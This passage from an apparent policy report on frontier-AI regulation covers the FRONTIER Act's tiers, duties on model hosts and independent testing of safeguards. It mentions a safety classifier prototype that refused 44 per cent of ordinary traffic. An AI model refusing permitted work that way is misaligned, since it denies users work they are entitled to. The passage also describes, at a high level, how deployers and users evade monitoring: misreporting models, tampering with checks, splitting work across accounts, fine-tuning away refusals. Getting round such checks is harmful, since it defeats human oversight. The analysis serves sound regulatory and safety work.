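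The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, combines this approach with a compute threshold. It applies only where a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it imposes heavier duties based on the size of the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the duties in each tier, which include those of the tiers below it.

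| Tier in the July bill | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

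*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It praises the bill for closing a loophole in an earlier draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties. The July bill closes the loophole only partly, because a company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $10 billion and earned nothing would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

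The definition of spending treats the two kinds of safety work differently, much as the compute thresholds do. It covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. A company that had spent $990 million would reach the $1 billion threshold by spending another $10 million on outside safety tests, although the European Commission excludes the compute for such tests from its count. The definition doesn't list the cost of running filters, so using a filter every day probably wouldn't count, though building it might count as development.

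Any measure of spending also depends on accounting rules. The House bill counts spending regardless of how a company records it in its accounts. A draft statute by Ball counts only expenditures that are recognised under standard American accounting principles and mainly attributable to frontier research and development. Ball's definition is easier to check against audited accounts but leaves more room to dispute what a cost was mainly for.

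Spending tiers can't help with a small model if the law applies a compute test first. Under the July bill, the example model's developer would have no duties, however rich it was, unless it also had a model above 10^26 operations. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Under the bill, the regulator must consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware when setting thresholds, but those improvements are a reason to lower them, because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute. A pure spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan favour would avoid this problem, but it would miss a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's model, and it wouldn't show which of a large company's models needed protection.

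The July bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In two statements published by Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge supported the bill, and Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, praised the bill's auditing provisions but wanted further improvements. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had published a revised version without the original co-leader, the Republican Jay Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July text, it doesn't override stronger state laws.

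### Duties on the companies that run models

A host can see who is using a model, how much inference they buy and whether a filter is running, which no test before release can show. A law could require hosts to check customers' identities, keep logs or filter requests. These duties would apply to any model above a chosen level of risk, whatever its training compute.

*Beyond Training* is the most systematic study of what hosts could do. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring AI use, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules, and rates how ready each one is on a four-point scale. Fifteen got the top rating, which means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production. The lower ratings mean, in order, that the technology needs two or three years of work, that it needs five to ten years, and that nobody has built a working version.

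A top rating means only that the technical basis exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second rater checked only seven. The two agreed on five, and the second rater scored the other two one step lower. If the same pattern held for the whole list, about six ratings would drop a step. Ansari's measure of agreement, in which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. A sample of seven is too small for either figure to be reliable.

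More importantly, Ansari found that how well the mechanisms work depends on who tries to defeat them. Ansari considered developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of skill. The mechanisms work reasonably well when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None was adequate against a deployer with state-level resources, which could misreport which model it was running or tamper with the checks. Skilled users can also spread a suspicious project across many accounts. Fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, although controls on the host's platform can survive it.

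The Commission counts inference that generates private training data toward the EU's training threshold, but not inference used to serve users. Ansari's claim that the threshold doesn't address inference is therefore only partly right. The Code of Practice also requires developers above the threshold to consider inference compute in their tests. However, the EU rules place no general duty on hosts.

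Much of the thinking about requiring cloud companies to identify their customers began with training. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari discusses, proposed that these companies identify customers who develop advanced AI, as banks identify account holders. A customer who rents thousands of chips for months is easy to notice. The same check is harder to apply to inference, which arrives in millions of small requests, many from software. A duty could start with customers who buy unusually large amounts of reasoning, but the host would need to know something about the requests to distinguish an attacker from a legitimate business.

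Storing logs wouldn't be expensive. At four characters per token, the example service would produce about 400 gigabytes of plain text a day, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The larger problem is users' privacy. A law could reduce the harm by requiring long storage only for flagged exchanges, but any evidence the filter missed would then be lost.

Training an activation probe as a filter is hard to justify for one airline chatbot, but a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model for thousands of customers can spread the cost over all of them. A legal duty on hosts to filter would also stop deployers from saving money by leaving the filter out, unless they moved to a host abroad or ran the model themselves.

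A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 proposed a new AI safety office and oversight of hosts, the companies that rent out computing infrastructure. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that extends export controls to certain foreign data centre activities involving remote access to computing power (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, 2026). Export controls mainly limit who can get computing power, whereas a duty to filter would govern what a host does for customers it may lawfully serve.

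None of this covers private use, because someone who runs a model on their own chips has no host to check their identity or run a filter. Ansari treats private use as a limit on the study's coverage and doesn't rate it separately.

### Attacking the safeguards

Another proposal is to measure how well the protection works. Independent testers would attack the complete system and record how long they took to get dangerous help from it. A developer could pass with a filter, better safety training or a combination, so it could choose whichever was cheapest. This is the only proposal here that would directly reward a developer for a good filter.

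The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains parts of this idea. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer uses a third party to assess whether its safety measures work. A very large developer must also retain a licensed verification organisation that can access its unredacted records at any time. The organisation can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it. It can also lose the licence if its methods become obsolete. These rules give the organisation a reason to keep looking for new attacks.

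The bill's measure of success is less convincing. Under it, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can claim enormous benefits for a popular model, so this standard could allow weak safeguards. A minimum level of resistance to attack would be easier to enforce.

Setting that minimum would be difficult because serious failures are rare. Outsiders found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newest classifiers, or 0.005 per thousand. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the true rate, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, would be 0.024 per thousand. That is nearly five times the measured rate and higher than the rate measured for the first-generation classifiers. To show with the same confidence that the true rate was below 0.005 per thousand, testers would need about 600,000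 attempts without a success. Real attackers also learn from one another, so one discovery can quickly lead to many more.

A regulator should therefore consider the testers' skill and hours as well as the number of attempts. It would also need to limit false refusals, since Anthropic's first prototype resisted attack partly by refusing 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Testing would have to continue after release, because a host can weaken a filter by changing one setting.

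For open-weight models, the test has to exclude filters and include fine-tuning, and most current safeguards would quickly fail it. The result is most useful before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private.

Safeguard tests also don't show which models need safeguards. A very capable model may need strong ones, but a weak model may be harmless even if it refuses nothing. A regulator would first have to choose which models to examine, using a capability test, training compute or company size.

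### The proposals in three cases

The first case in the table is a capable model that its developer hosts with filters as good as Anthropic's newest. The second is a small hosted model, below the compute thresholds, that becomes capable by reasoning at length. The third is a capable open-weight model that someone runs privately after removing its refusals.

| Proposal | Hosted model with strong filters | Small model that reasons at length | Open-weight model run privately |
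|---|---|---|---|
| Combined training and inference score | May cover the model, but gives no credit for the filters | Covers it if the reasoning budget is large enough | Can't measure the user's inference |
| MIRI's training and post-training caps | Apply to training, while filters use none of the allowance | Allow it if training stays within both caps | Miss cheap fine-tuning on a small cluster |
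| Capability tests | Cover the model whether or not it has filters | Cover it if testers allow enough reasoning | Can inform the decision to publish, but can't control later use |
| FRONTIER Act tiers (July text) | Cover the developer if it passes the compute test, with more duties for larger companies | Miss it, unless the developer also has a model above 10^26 | Can reach a large original developer, but not the private user |
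| Duties on hosts | Can require the host to keep the filters on | Can reveal heavy use and require filtering | Don't work without an outside host |
| Tests of safeguards | Give the developer credit if the filters work | Work if another rule selects the model for testing | Can reveal weak safeguards before release, but can't protect existing copies |
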